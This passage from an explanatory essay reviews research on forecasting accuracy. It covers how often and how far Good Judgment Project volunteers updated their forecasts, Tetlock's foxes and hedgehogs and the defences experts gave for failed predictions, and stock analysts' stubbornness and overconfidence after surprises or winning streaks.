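The closest published measure of this commitment is a simple count of how many predictions each person made per question. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 volunteers over the first two years and found an average of 1.58, or about one further prediction for every two questions. The table shows how strongly this and other measures correlated with accuracy. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes both measures follow a bell curve.

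| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per question | 0.49 | 66% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Pattern-reasoning test | 0.23 | 57% |
| Political knowledge (second-year test) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% |

By this measure, updating predicted accuracy about twice as well as the best single test of intelligence. Measured by the share of variation each accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, it was more than four times as good. When Mellers and colleagues put all the measures into one model, updating was only about one and a half times as important as intelligence. In the models of Chang and colleagues, the ratio was about three in the first two years, but in the last two the figure for updating was smaller than the one for cognitive ability.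 These ratios depend partly on the units, so "three times" is unreliable. It is fairer to say that updating was the better predictor early in the tournament.

A forecaster might return to a question because she doubts her first answer, but also because she wants to win or has spare time. Mellers and colleagues treated the number of predictions as a sign of effort and engagement. The scoring also rewarded people for returning, because each forecast counted every day until its owner changed it. Suppose two people give a treaty a 40% chance on a question that is open for 100 days. After 50 days the talks collapse. One person lowers her forecast to 5%, and the other never looks at the question again. There is no treaty, and on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, the first person scores 0.08 and the second 0.16. Their first forecasts were equally good, and anyone who had read the news could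 have made the same change.

When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. Atanasov and colleagues found the same with 515 forecasters over all four years of the tournament. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than other forecasters, but their last forecasts were much better. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links.

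The link with humility is weaker. In the first two years, people's scores for open-mindedness had almost no relation to how often they updated (a correlation of 0.05), though Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent updaters were somewhat more open-minded. They also found that people who often returned to a question only to enter the same number again were less accurate than others with similar habits. This could be a sign of stubbornness, but the difference was tiny, and it was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

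The volunteers were not randomly assigned to update more often, so doing well could also have led them to update more. A forecaster who sees her name near the top of the leaderboard has a good reason to keep coming back.

### Small changes of mind

How far people moved their forecasts predicted accuracy even better than how often they moved them. Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and her accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question couldn't produce the link. They then split people into four groups. The scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, and a high figure is good only in the last column:

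| Typical updates | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The best group beat the worst by 0.140. Better calibration accounts for only 0.021 of this, and better resolution for the rest. So people who made frequent, small updates had more realistic confidence, but their main advantage was that they were better at telling which events would happen.

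Atanasov and colleagues warn against advising people to change their forecasts a little at a time, even though training made updates 12% smaller on average. When they shrank everyone's updates on a computer, the final forecasts got worse, by up to 4%. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved the forecasts, but only by 0.3%. The best forecasters made small updates because their first forecasts were already good.

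This simulation is also some evidence that pride did not hold the volunteers back much. If they had been clinging to their first answers, as people do in the experiments on commitment, larger updates should have helped them a lot. They seem to have moved by nearly the right amount. However, the simulation could only enlarge updates that people made, so it is no evidence about forecasters who were too stubborn to make any.

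### Open-mindedness

Psychologists measure willingness to be wrong more directly by testing for actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. They ask people how far they agree with statements about how one should think. In 2013, Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers reported three studies in which people estimated uncertain quantities. Those who scored higher on open-mindedness were more accurate, apparently because they gathered more information before answering. Persistence and enjoyment of thinking, which the researchers also measured, did not predict accuracy.

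The tournament results are much weaker. Mellers and colleagues found the correlation of 0.10 shown above, which is statistically significant but accounts for only 1% of the differences between forecasters. Chang and colleagues found that open-mindedness made no significant difference in any of the four years in their full models, which also included training, cognitive ability and updating.

Those models control for how often people update, so they would hide any benefit that open-minded people get from looking for news and revising their forecasts. But this can't explain much of the null result, because open-mindedness was not significant in any year when Chang and colleagues tested it alone.

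Results from a later US government tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, were just as mixed. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report a correlation with accuracy of 0.15 in one season and zero in another. They also report that whether people described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not predict accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, although Tetlock had found the distinction useful with political experts.

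The questionnaire may be at fault. The project's volunteers rated their own open-mindedness at an average of 5.9 out of 7, which leaves little room to tell them apart. People who consider themselves open-minded may also be flattering themselves, which is the habit the questionnaire is supposed to detect. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest ignoring what people say about themselves and watching how often they update their forecasts. That is sensible advice for picking a team of forecasters, but it doesn't help to separate humility from hard work, since either could lead to frequent updating.

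### Less bias, less noise or more information

Training, teamwork and selecting the best people all improved accuracy, and there are three ways they could have done it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a model to separate them. They explain the idea with a fair coin that someone tosses twice, while forecasters give the probability of two heads. The right answer for someone who knows nothing else is 25%. From their example, one can work out what each kind of error costs, on the 0-to-1 scale:

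| Forecaster | What she says | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Has no information and makes no errors | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Has information: she sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.13 |
| Has a bias: she thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.20 |
| Has noise: she sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The noisy forecaster's forecasts average 25%, which is exactly right, but she does worse than the biased one. Her forecasts vary as much as those of the woman who saw the first toss, but her variation is unrelated to the outcome.

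For real events, the model assumes that all the relevant evidence, including evidence that nobody has yet, adds up to a number Z\*, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster has her own reading of the evidence, Z. Then:

Bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

Information = covariance of Z and Z\*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so a forecaster has more information if her reading tends to be high when the true balance of evidence is high. Any other variation in her reading is noise. Satopää and colleagues estimated bias, information and noise for pairs of groups, such as trained and untrained forecasters, mostly from predictions made 30 days before the outcome. Because the benefit of reducing noise depends on the existing levels of bias and information, they changed the three quantities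 one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the results to calculate each one's share of the improvement.

Noise reduction contributed the most in all three methods, even in training that was meant to correct biases. Among people who worked alone, the course hardly changed the bias, from 0.46 to 0.45. A bias that large would lead a forecaster with no noise and no information about the particular question to give a 33% chance to events that happen about 19% of the time. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blogger's summary of the results, describes the effect of training on noise as small and that of teamwork as large. Teamwork also gave people more information in the short term and reduced their bias in the long term.

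Ego may matter more than this suggests, because "bias" has a narrower meaning in the model than in everyday use, where it includes vanity and wishful thinking. Satopää and colleagues arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and they defined bias as expecting too much or too little change on average. Suppose a volunteer wants one president to fall and another to survive. She will put the chance of change too high in the first country and too low in the second. Her errors cancel out on average, so they are classed as noise.

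The model would also count much overconfidence as noise. The woman who trusted the unrelated toss said 0% or 50% when she should have said 25%, and would look overconfident to an observer. So the model shows that the project's methods made forecasts less erratic, but it doesn't show whether the erratic ones came from pride, wishes, carelessness or bad luck with the news.

### Forecasters with more at stake

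The project's better forecasters were also competitive, which fits Tetlock's remark that superforecasters are proud of being right. Since everyone could see the leaderboard, nobody knows how these forecasters would have done without one. Competitive people may have returned to their questions more often. If so, the wish to win would explain a habit that Tetlock and Gardner present as a commitment to self-improvement.

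Atanasov and Himmelstein found that volunteers whose first forecasts were closer to 0% or 100% were slightly more accurate than those who stayed near the middle. The bolder forecasters had better resolution, and their calibration was not significantly worse. Volunteers' ratings of their own expertise had zero correlation with their accuracy.

In 2020, Igor Grossmann and a large group of colleagues ran a different kind of tournament, in which the participants had more to lose. They invited social scientists to predict how American society would change over the following year, on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In results published in 2023, the scientists did no better on average than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of members of the public. But teams whose members had published on the topic were more accurate than other teams.

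Someone who has published on political polarisation knows more about it than most people, but she also has a reputation to protect and may want to see a particular theory confirmed. Her stake may have made her more careful, or it may have hurt her accuracy less than her knowledge helped. In medicine, the effects of knowledge and personal stake seem to have nearly cancelled out. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which doctors who had worked on a clinical trial predicted whether the treatment would prove effective. The doctors presumably knew the trial better than outsiders did and had more reason to hope for a good result. They were slightly less accurate than independent observers, though the difference could easily be chance.

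## Political experts questioned again after their predictions failed

Most of the tournament's volunteers had no theory of Zimbabwe or Serbia to defend, but Tetlock's earlier research was on specialists who had often spent years arguing for one view of a country. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls how American experts saw the Soviet Union before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Liberals worried that President Reagan was driving Soviet leaders back towards Stalinism. Conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but that the system would never change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet nearly everyone felt afterwards that they had been right. Conservatives, for example, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

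### Going back to the experts

Tetlock tested whether experts do this. He asked specialists on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada to predict what would happen there about five years later, and to say how sure they were. When the time was up, he questioned them again. He published the results in 1998 in *Close Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses*.

Experts who had been at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time, according to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, which discusses one of Tetlock's articles on this research. Well-calibrated experts would have been right at least 80% of the time.

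The experts looked extremely overconfident, but this may be partly because many of their forecasts depended on the same event. When the Soviet Union collapsed, everyone who had predicted its survival was wrong at once. If it had survived, the same experts, reasoning the same way, might have looked well calibrated. The study is better evidence of how experts reacted to being wrong, because it compares people who had watched the same events.

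Tetlock found that experts lost little confidence when their predictions failed. According to Bet On It, experts with more reason to be surprised by events stayed nearly as confident in their understanding of political causes as those with less. In the earlier example of an expert who is 70% sure of her theory, Bayes' rule would lower her confidence to 40% after a miss and raise it to 86% after a hit. If two experts started equally confident and only one predicted correctly, their confidence afterward should therefore have differed widely.

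Experts whose predictions failed should end up closer in confidence to those whose predictions came true if the event was a poor test of their theories. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in her theory, which gives the government an 80% chance of falling, and the rival theory gives it a 70% chance. Her confidence should drop only to 61% if the government survives and rise only to 73% if it falls. Some of Tetlock's experts may have been in this position.

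### "I was almost right"

The experts who had been wrong used several belief-system defences to protect their theories.

One defense was that conditions had changed. Many forecasts assume that something else, such as the economy or the leadership, will stay the same. If it doesn't, an expert can say that her theory never covered the new conditions. This is a fair answer if she stated the assumption beforehand. Otherwise, she can always use this defense, because something always changes over five years.

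Another defence was that the predicted event almost happened. Experts who had expected the Soviet Union to survive could say that the hardliners' coup against Gorbachev in 1991 might have saved communism. Those who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, in which 49.4% of Quebec's voters chose independence. A vote that close is evidence that giving the separatists a 45% chance was reasonable, but an expert who had given them 95% was still much too sure.

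Some experts said only their timing was off. Canada might yet break up, so an expert can keep predicting it for the rest of her career. To make this defence testable, she would have to give a new date and probability.

Others said that nobody can predict politics, so the exercise was not serious. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes Bet On It, asks why people who believed this had given such high probabilities. Collins reports that experts who at first thought they were good forecasters sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end.

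Tetlock cautioned that some of these defences may be sound, and it is hard to show that any single one is an excuse. The best evidence that the defences protect experts' theories is that experts used them unevenly. For example, if the Soviet coup nearly succeeded, experts who had predicted the collapse of communism were nearly wrong. But according to Bet On It, experts who had been right very rarely conceded that they had nearly been wrong.

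Even this imbalance doesn't prove that pride was responsible. An expert who thought the Soviet state was strong had good reason to expect it to survive, and later to think the coup could have worked. Another who thought the state was rotten could just as honestly predict its collapse and think the coup hopeless. Like Alice and Brian with their crime report, they can disagree about new evidence because they started with different beliefs.

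### Experts who dislike loose ends

The 1998 study also measured experts' need for closure, or their desire to reach a conclusion quickly and their dislike of ambiguity. According to Mellers and colleagues, experts with a greater need for closure rejected what-if stories that would prove their theories wrong and embraced those that would prove them right. Such an expert might insist that the Soviet system would have turned brutal even without Stalin, then argue that a better-organised coup would have saved it in 1991.

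These experts accepted that small accidents had changed history only when this helped defend their theories, so a general belief in the importance of accidents doesn't explain their answers. The pattern suggests that people who dislike ambiguity use near misses to avoid the discomfort of an unsettled question.

But it is only a correlation, and the influence could run the other way. An expert who is already sure of her theory may find the defences convincing because they fit it. People who make bolder predictions also have more failures to explain. To find out whether the defences keep confidence high, a researcher would have to stop a randomly chosen group of experts from using them and see whether their confidence fell further than that of the other experts.

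### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock reported the full project in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) count 284 experts and 82,361 forecasts by 2003. According to Collins, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Most questions offered three possible outcomes. For example, an expert might have to divide ten points among economic growth below 1.75%, growth between 1.75% and 3.25%, and growth above 3.25%.

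Tetlock looked for what separated the better forecasters from the worse ones. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. How the experts thought made the most difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale from foxes, who have many ideas, to hedgehogs, who have one big idea. The names come from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous.

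Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives approximate scores from the book. They are not Brier scores, and higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Experts on average | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each country's recent past | 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.070 |

The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, which Tetlock compared to a chimp throwing darts. The foxes did better than the hedgehogs but worse than a simple rule that projected recent trends forward. The best foxes' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%, while elaborate statistical models accounted for 47%.

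Foxes predicted better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs predicted worse. One possible explanation, based on Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, is that hedgehogs who know more about a country can build a more convincing case for what they already believe. Another is that they have more of their self-image at stake in their own field. The result is consistent with either explanation, or both.

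The fox–hedgehog result may be partly luck, because Tetlock found it by comparing many possible predictors. In the later tournament, whether volunteers called themselves foxes or hedgehogs did not predict their accuracy, and Mellers and colleagues found that their need for closure didn't either. But this is a weak reason to doubt the result for experts, because the volunteers classified themselves with a single question, a cruder measure than Tetlock's questionnaire, and most were not defending a life's work.

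### How far they changed their minds

For some forecasts, Tetlock compared how much the experts changed their beliefs with how much Bayes' rule required. He used their own estimates of how likely the event was if their view was right and if a rival view was right. When their predictions failed, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs only 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident. When predictions succeeded, foxes made 60% of the required change and hedgehogs 80%, according to Steve LeCompte's review of the book for the investment site CXO Advisory.

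In the example, these shares would have the following effect on an expert who starts out 70% sure of her theory:

| | After a miss | After a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 40% | 86% |
| Fox | 52% | 80% |
| Hedgehog | 64% | 83% |

The foxes learned too slowly, but about equally slowly from hits and misses. Suppose the expert has one hit and then one miss, on two questions with the same odds. Under Bayes' rule, she should end up 64% sure of her theory. A fox would also end up at 64%, because her two updating errors roughly cancel out. A hedgehog would end up at 78%, more confident than when she started, when she should have become less confident. Such an expert can become steadily more confident in a theory that keeps failing.

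However, the hedgehogs might have looked stubborn because they had exaggerated their predictions. Suppose the expert says that her theory gives the government an 80% chance of falling, but really thinks the chance is 50%. She then follows Bayes' rule perfectly, using the figure she believes. To Tetlock, she would seem to have made only 25% of the required change after a miss and 59% after a hit, an imbalance in the same direction as the hedgehogs'. Her mistake was to make a bolder prediction than she believed, and pride could cause that as easily as it could cause stubbornness.

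Foxes and hedgehogs also shared a simpler error. Collins reports that experts nearly always gave the odds that would apply if their own view were correct. The expert in the example would give the government an 80% chance of falling, based on her theory. But she is only 70% sure of that theory, and under the rival theory the chance is 30%. Weighting the two theories by how likely she thinks each is, she should say 65%. If that is the true chance, her 80% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, no better than saying 50%. She could avoid this error without feedback by asking what she would predict if her theory were wrong.

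### Attempts to rescue the hedgehogs

Hedgehogs raised several objections to their poor scores, and Tetlock tried adjusting the scoring to meet them. One objection was that they had made "the right mistake". An analyst might overestimate the chance of war on purpose, because failing to foresee a war is worse than giving a false alarm. Tetlock penalised such errors less, but the foxes stayed ahead. An analyst who believed the chance of war was 10% could also have reported that figure and said it was high enough to prepare for.

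He also gave extra credit for bold predictions that came true. Hedgehogs assigned probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes, and they were sometimes spectacularly right, but no reasonable bonus made up for the times they were badly wrong. Adjusting for question difficulty didn't close the gap either, since it helped both groups.

Giving credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs more than the foxes, because the hedgehogs had more misses. Suppose a hedgehog gave Canada a 90% chance of breaking up and a fox gave it 30%. Their Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.09. If the scorer counts Canada as having gone 40% of the way towards breaking up, the penalties drop to 0.25 and 0.01, so the hedgehog gains seven times as much as the fox. Even so, LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments could make the two groups' scores equal.

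Some hedgehogs argued that their theories were about the long run, and that five or ten years was too short a test. But the hedgehogs in the study held conflicting theories. History can't be heading towards both free markets everywhere and socialism, so most of them must be wrong about the long run too.

Foxes admitted, rather reluctantly, that they examined unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, while hedgehogs said this was right. The hedgehogs' best defence may be that an established theory deserves some protection from one odd result. They have a point, since a physicist should not abandon a well-tested law because of one strange reading. But LeCompte reports that the quality of unwelcome evidence made less difference to hedgehogs than to foxes. That is harder to excuse than a high standard of proof, because a careful sceptic should still be more impressed by a good study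 than by a poor one.

### Questions that were hard for everyone

Caplan thinks the book makes experts in general look worse than they are. He explained on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock left out questions experts would have found too easy to be worth their time, which are the ones on which they agree and usually do well. On this view, the book shows that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, but does not show how reliable they are about the core findings of their field.

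In a later post on Econlib (2007), Caplan added that the questions made it too easy to score well by guessing at random. Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, so a random guesser could not predict, for example, that the economy would grow by a million per cent. Caplan also noted that in the book's one comparison with ordinary people, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than both the experts and random guessing.

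Caplan is probably right that the comparison with chimps is unfair to experts. Collins agrees, but thinks a simple rule such as "expect recent trends to continue" is a better standard than either chimps or undergraduates. The experts did badly against that rule too. Caplan's argument also doesn't explain why the hedgehogs did worse than the foxes, who had to answer the same kind of difficult questions.

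### Why a group of hedgehogs does well

Hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts. The foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes.

Averaging forecasts helps hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs' errors are larger and point in different directions. Suppose a reform has a 50% chance of succeeding. If one hedgehog says 90% and another says 10%, each has an expected Brier score of 0.41, and averaging their forecasts to 50% improves the score to 0.25. Two foxes who say 60% and 40% would each score 0.26, so averaging would improve their score by only 0.01. Two hedgehogs who both say 90% would gain nothing, so a newspaper that hires only columnists it agrees with loses the benefit of averaging.

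Tschoegl and Armstrong argue that hedgehogs are useful to people who consult several forecasters. Tschoegl spent six years as a bank economist in Tokyo, where his clients compared forecasts from many firms. He suggests that they in effect consulted four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, then used the average as the forecast and the spread as a measure of risk. A hedgehog who moved towards the consensus would be no use to them, because they already had four foxes.

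The clients also wanted the hedgehog to believe what he said. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite experiments in which sincere dissenters made a group think harder about opposing arguments than devil's advocates did. If that holds for forecasting, a stubborn expert's conviction could help listeners even while it makes his own forecasts worse. That would help only if listeners also heard the other side, and many television viewers hear one confident pundit at a time.

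### Pride or a way of thinking

Tetlock kept the experts' forecasts confidential, so nobody risked public embarrassment by admitting a mistake to him. Those who used the defences anyway may have been protecting their self-image, or repeating what they had already said in public. The experts also had little reason to work hard on their answers, many of which were probably quick guesses. An expert whose forecasts were going to appear in a newspaper might have taken more care over them and defended them more fiercely.

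Some hedgehogs also excused their failed predictions by saying they had made them to influence events or to please reporters who wanted a good quote. Tetlock checked this and found that experts with such motives were no more likely to be hedgehogs and no less accurate than the others, according to LeCompte. This counts against the idea that hedgehogs forecast badly because they want attention, though it relies on the experts being frank about their motives. Famous experts may have been less accurate because journalists prefer to quote people who sound certain.

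Tetlock also could not assign people at random to be foxes or hedgehogs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their accuracy. The scenario exercise should have made hedgehogs more open-minded but did not. Being a hedgehog is also not the same as being vain. A modest scholar who never speaks to reporters may explain everything with one theory because she finds it beautiful, and a vain scholar may take pride in seeing every side of a question.

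## The records of analysts, economists and prediction markets

Stock analysts at brokerage firms publish forecasts under their own names and learn the results every three months, whereas Tetlock's experts made their forecasts in private and waited years. Analysts predict a company's profit per share in dollars and cents, so they can't easily claim later to have meant something else. Their reputation is at stake as well as their pride, because clients choose which analysts to listen to.

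Researchers can study more than a million analyst forecasts, but they can't randomly give some analysts more to lose than others. They also see only what analysts published, which may differ from what the analysts believed.

### Standing apart and being wrong

*Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* (Beshears and Milkman, 2011) tested whether analysts stick to an unusual forecast after the first results go against it. The study used quarterly and annual profit forecasts that 6,202 analysts at 432 brokerage firms made about 3,513 companies between 1990 and 2008. Beshears and Milkman compared each analyst's last annual forecast before a quarterly announcement with her first new one afterwards, for a total of 130,499 pairs.

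They illustrate the result with two invented analysts, here called Ellen and Fay. The consensus (the median forecast) is that a company will earn $1.00 per share in the first quarter. Fay's forecast matches the consensus, and Ellen's is higher. The company then reports earnings of $0.90 per share.

| | Ellen | Fay |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter forecast | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| Annual forecast before the news | $4.40 | $4.00 |
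| Annual forecast with the real first quarter put in | $4.20 | $3.90 |
| New annual forecast | $4.19 | $3.84 |
| Cut to the other three quarters | $0.01 | $0.06 |

Ellen had the bigger surprise but barely changed her view of the rest of the year. She lowered her annual forecast by 21 cents after a 20-cent surprise, while Fay lowered hers by 16 cents after a 10-cent surprise. For each cent of surprise, Ellen cut her forecast by about a third less than Fay did.

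Real analysts differed by about the same proportion. For every extra 10 cents of surprise, an analyst at the consensus moved her annual forecast by 5.7 cents. An analyst whose quarterly forecast had been one standard deviation from the consensus, in the wrong direction, moved hers by only 3.8 cents. Beshears and Milkman compared each analyst's revisions with her own revisions for the same company at other times, so the difference isn't just due to some people always revising less. The result held for both good and bad surprises, so optimism alone doesn't explain it.

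Beshears and Milkman recalculated the forecasts with the extra stubbornness removed, and the new ones were significantly more accurate. Ellen might have had a good reason to hold firm, such as a conversation with the company's biggest customer, but if analysts in her position usually knew something their colleagues didn't, their stubbornness should have made them more accurate. The analysts would have done best by moving their forecasts about 6.0 cents for every 10 cents of surprise, slightly more than their colleagues at the consensus.

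The harm was small, though. The average surprise on a $50 share was about 10 cents, so an analyst who was one standard deviation out in the wrong direction would have revised her forecast by about 2 cents less than her colleagues. The average error in the annual forecasts was 32 cents.

Years of experience made no significant difference to how stubborn analysts were. Like the football fans, they had plenty of quick feedback, but it did not correct their bias.

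Analysts can still have good reason to depart from the consensus. Beshears and Milkman cite a 2005 study by Michael Clement and Senyo Tse, who found that forecasts far from the consensus were on average more accurate than the rest. Analysts tend to copy each other, so one who breaks away has often learned something new. Publishing such a forecast takes some confidence, which may also make the forecast harder to give up when the first results are bad.

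Other field studies suggest that people judge a decision more harshly when it was someone else's. F. David Schoorman found in 1988 that supervisors who had supported hiring or promoting an employee later rated that employee's work more favourably than other supervisors did, while those who had opposed the decision gave lower ratings. Barry Staw and two colleagues followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their executives changed. The new executives had no pride invested in those loans, but they also had a selfish reason to write them off, since early losses would count against their predecessors and make their own later results look better.

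### Whether clients reward stubbornness

An analyst might stick to a forecast she knows is too high because doing so helps her reputation, as in the models described earlier. Clients may admire conviction, or may remember the one time she held out against everyone and was right.

In 2002 and 2003, US regulators investigated whether analysts' forecasts served the investment bankers at their own firms. Firms then had to separate the two groups and stop paying analysts out of banking fees. Beshears and Milkman found that analysts were about equally stubborn before and after this change, so the old arrangements with bankers can't have been the main reason for their stubbornness.

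They also looked at who won a place on the "All-America" team, which *Institutional Investor* magazine chooses by surveying analysts' clients. About 380 analysts a year receive some recognition, and those who do tend to earn more. A typical analyst with no earlier award had a 4.0% chance of winning one. The chance was 0.3 percentage points lower for an analyst who was one standard deviation more stubborn than average after wrong forecasts. This difference was about the same whether stubbornness had made the analyst's later forecasts more or less accurate. Clients tended to favour analysts whose annual forecasts were more accurate, but they did not seem to mind a quarterly forecast on the wrong side of the consensus. Analysts who often made such forecasts won slightly more recognition if they revised normally afterwards.

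This is reasonable evidence that clients don't reward stubbornness, although the effect is small and Beshears and Milkman call the analysis exploratory. Awards are also only a stand-in for pay, since a stubborn analyst might lose votes but bring in more trading commissions.

Even if money is not the reason, the reason may not be pride. Beshears and Milkman list other possible reasons, including paying too little attention to the announcement and staying too close to any earlier number. Analysts do have plenty of pride at stake. Lee, Aleksanyan and colleagues interviewed analysts whose share recommendations were failing, and point out that clients, colleagues and the media all see these failures. But the laboratory experiments showed that people can cling to a first answer even when they have almost nothing at stake, and analysts may be doing the same.

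### After a run of good forecasts

Success could distort a forecaster's judgment as much as failure does. If accuracy were pure luck, one analyst in sixteen would still beat the median four quarters in a row, and she would probably attribute the streak to skill.

In *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, Hilary and Menzly (2006) found that when analysts had been more accurate than the median over the previous four quarters, their next forecasts were less accurate and further from the consensus. They think these analysts gave themselves too much credit for a short run of success and then relied too heavily on their own judgment.

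Anyone who has been lucky should expect to do worse next time, so a drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence of overconfidence. The move away from the consensus is stronger evidence, because the end of a lucky streak gives a forecaster no reason to become bolder. An analyst who has correctly learned that she is good should also become bolder, but her bolder forecasts should be at least as accurate as her old ones. Becoming both bolder and less accurate looks more like overconfidence, though it could also be a calculated risk if a bad miss does less harm to an analyst with a good recent record.

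Company managers who forecast their own firms' earnings may have the same problem. Gilles Hilary and Charles Hsu found that managers who had issued a series of accurate short-term forecasts were more likely to issue a less accurate one next, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2012). Hilary and Hsu think overconfident managers give too much weight to private information and too little to public information.

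*Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* compared how currency forecasters rated their performance relative to their colleagues with how they actually performed. On average they overrated themselves moderately, though many underrated themselves. Forecasters with recent successes were more overconfident, and those with more years in the job were less so. The link with recent success supports the idea that success makes people overconfident, but it is a correlation, and the more confident forecasters may have been different from the start.

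A good run isn't only luck, however. In 1997, Praveen Sinha and two colleagues found that some analysts stay more accurate than others over time. An analyst with four good quarters should therefore raise her opinion of herself a little, but less than she would after forty.

### How much analysts trust their own research

Suppose the consensus for a company is $1.00 per share and an analyst's own research points to $1.20. If the two are equally reliable, her best forecast is $1.10. If she trusts her own research three times as much as the consensus, she will forecast $1.15. Nobody else can see her research, but people can infer from her results how much weight she gave it. If she regularly gives it too much, actual profits will on average fall short of her forecasts when they are above the consensus and exceed them when they are below it.

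Friesen and Weller (2006), in *Quantifying cognitive biases in analyst earnings forecasts*, modelled analysts who combine new information with what they can infer from colleagues' earlier forecasts. They found strong evidence that analysts overestimate the precision of their own information. Yet analysts also corrected for bias in other people's forecasts. They apparently knew that overconfidence was common but did not recognise it in themselves, so ignorance of statistics is an unlikely explanation.

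With far more data, Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, reached a different explanation. They studied 1,367,599 forecasts by 5,306 analysts from 1985 to 2001. They measured overweighting by comparing an analyst's error with her distance from the consensus:

Expected error = (1 − h/k) × (forecast − consensus)

Here k is the weight she gives her own research and h is the weight it deserves. In the example, k is 0.75 and h is 0.5, so a third of her 15-cent distance from the consensus, or 5 cents, is expected error. If she used the right weight, her distance from the consensus would not predict her error.

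Chen and Jiang found that analysts overweighted their own research on average. They did so more when it was more favourable to the company than the consensus was, and less when it was unfavourable. To find out why, Chen and Jiang compared what analysts should do if they are fooling themselves with what they should do if they are acting in their own interests:

| Comparison | If analysts are fooling themselves | If analysts follow their interests | What they did |
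|---|---|---|---|
| Less able analysts, given the same record | No difference | Overweight to a different degree | Overweighted more |
| Heavily traded shares, which earn commissions | No difference | Overweight more | Overweighted more |
| Companies that will later hire the analyst's firm | No difference | More favourable | More favourable |
| Forecasts just before results, when clients remember errors | No difference | More careful | More careful |

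They concluded that incentives matter more than psychological bias. Analysts who exaggerate when they can earn a commission, and stop when someone is about to check, seem able to control the exaggeration.

But Chen and Jiang's results are also consistent with overconfidence. Among analysts of equal ability, those with better track records overweighted their own research more, as Hilary and Menzly would expect. Analysts also did not become less optimistic after their earlier optimism proved wrong. They may have failed to learn from their mistakes or never believed their own forecasts.

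The first two columns of the table also rest on the assumption that people deceive themselves regardless of the consequences, but Bénabou and Tirole argued that people do so more when it harms them less. An analyst who sincerely believes a flattering forecast in March, then judges it more soberly the week before results, would fit both their theory and Chen and Jiang's. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed mental error than against wishful thinking.

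In *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026) use this idea to try to explain why the same analysts, following the same companies, react too little to news about profits and too much to news about investment spending. In their model, analysts enjoy believing that their information is precise, and how far they indulge this belief depends on how much it harms them. They underreact when the harm is large and overreact when it is small. If being wrong about investment spending harms them less than being wrong about profits, one motive could produce both errors. But the researchers built the model to explain this pattern, so its fit with the pattern is only weak evidence for it.

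Other researchers, Glover and Prawitt, argue in a report from Brigham Young University that analysts' distortion is mostly unintentional. Glover points out that an overly optimistic forecast tends to hurt a company, because its share price usually falls when it misses the consensus. This is a good objection to the claim that analysts flatter companies' managers, but it does not explain why analysts would exaggerate more where there are more commissions to earn.

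### Economists who want to be noticed

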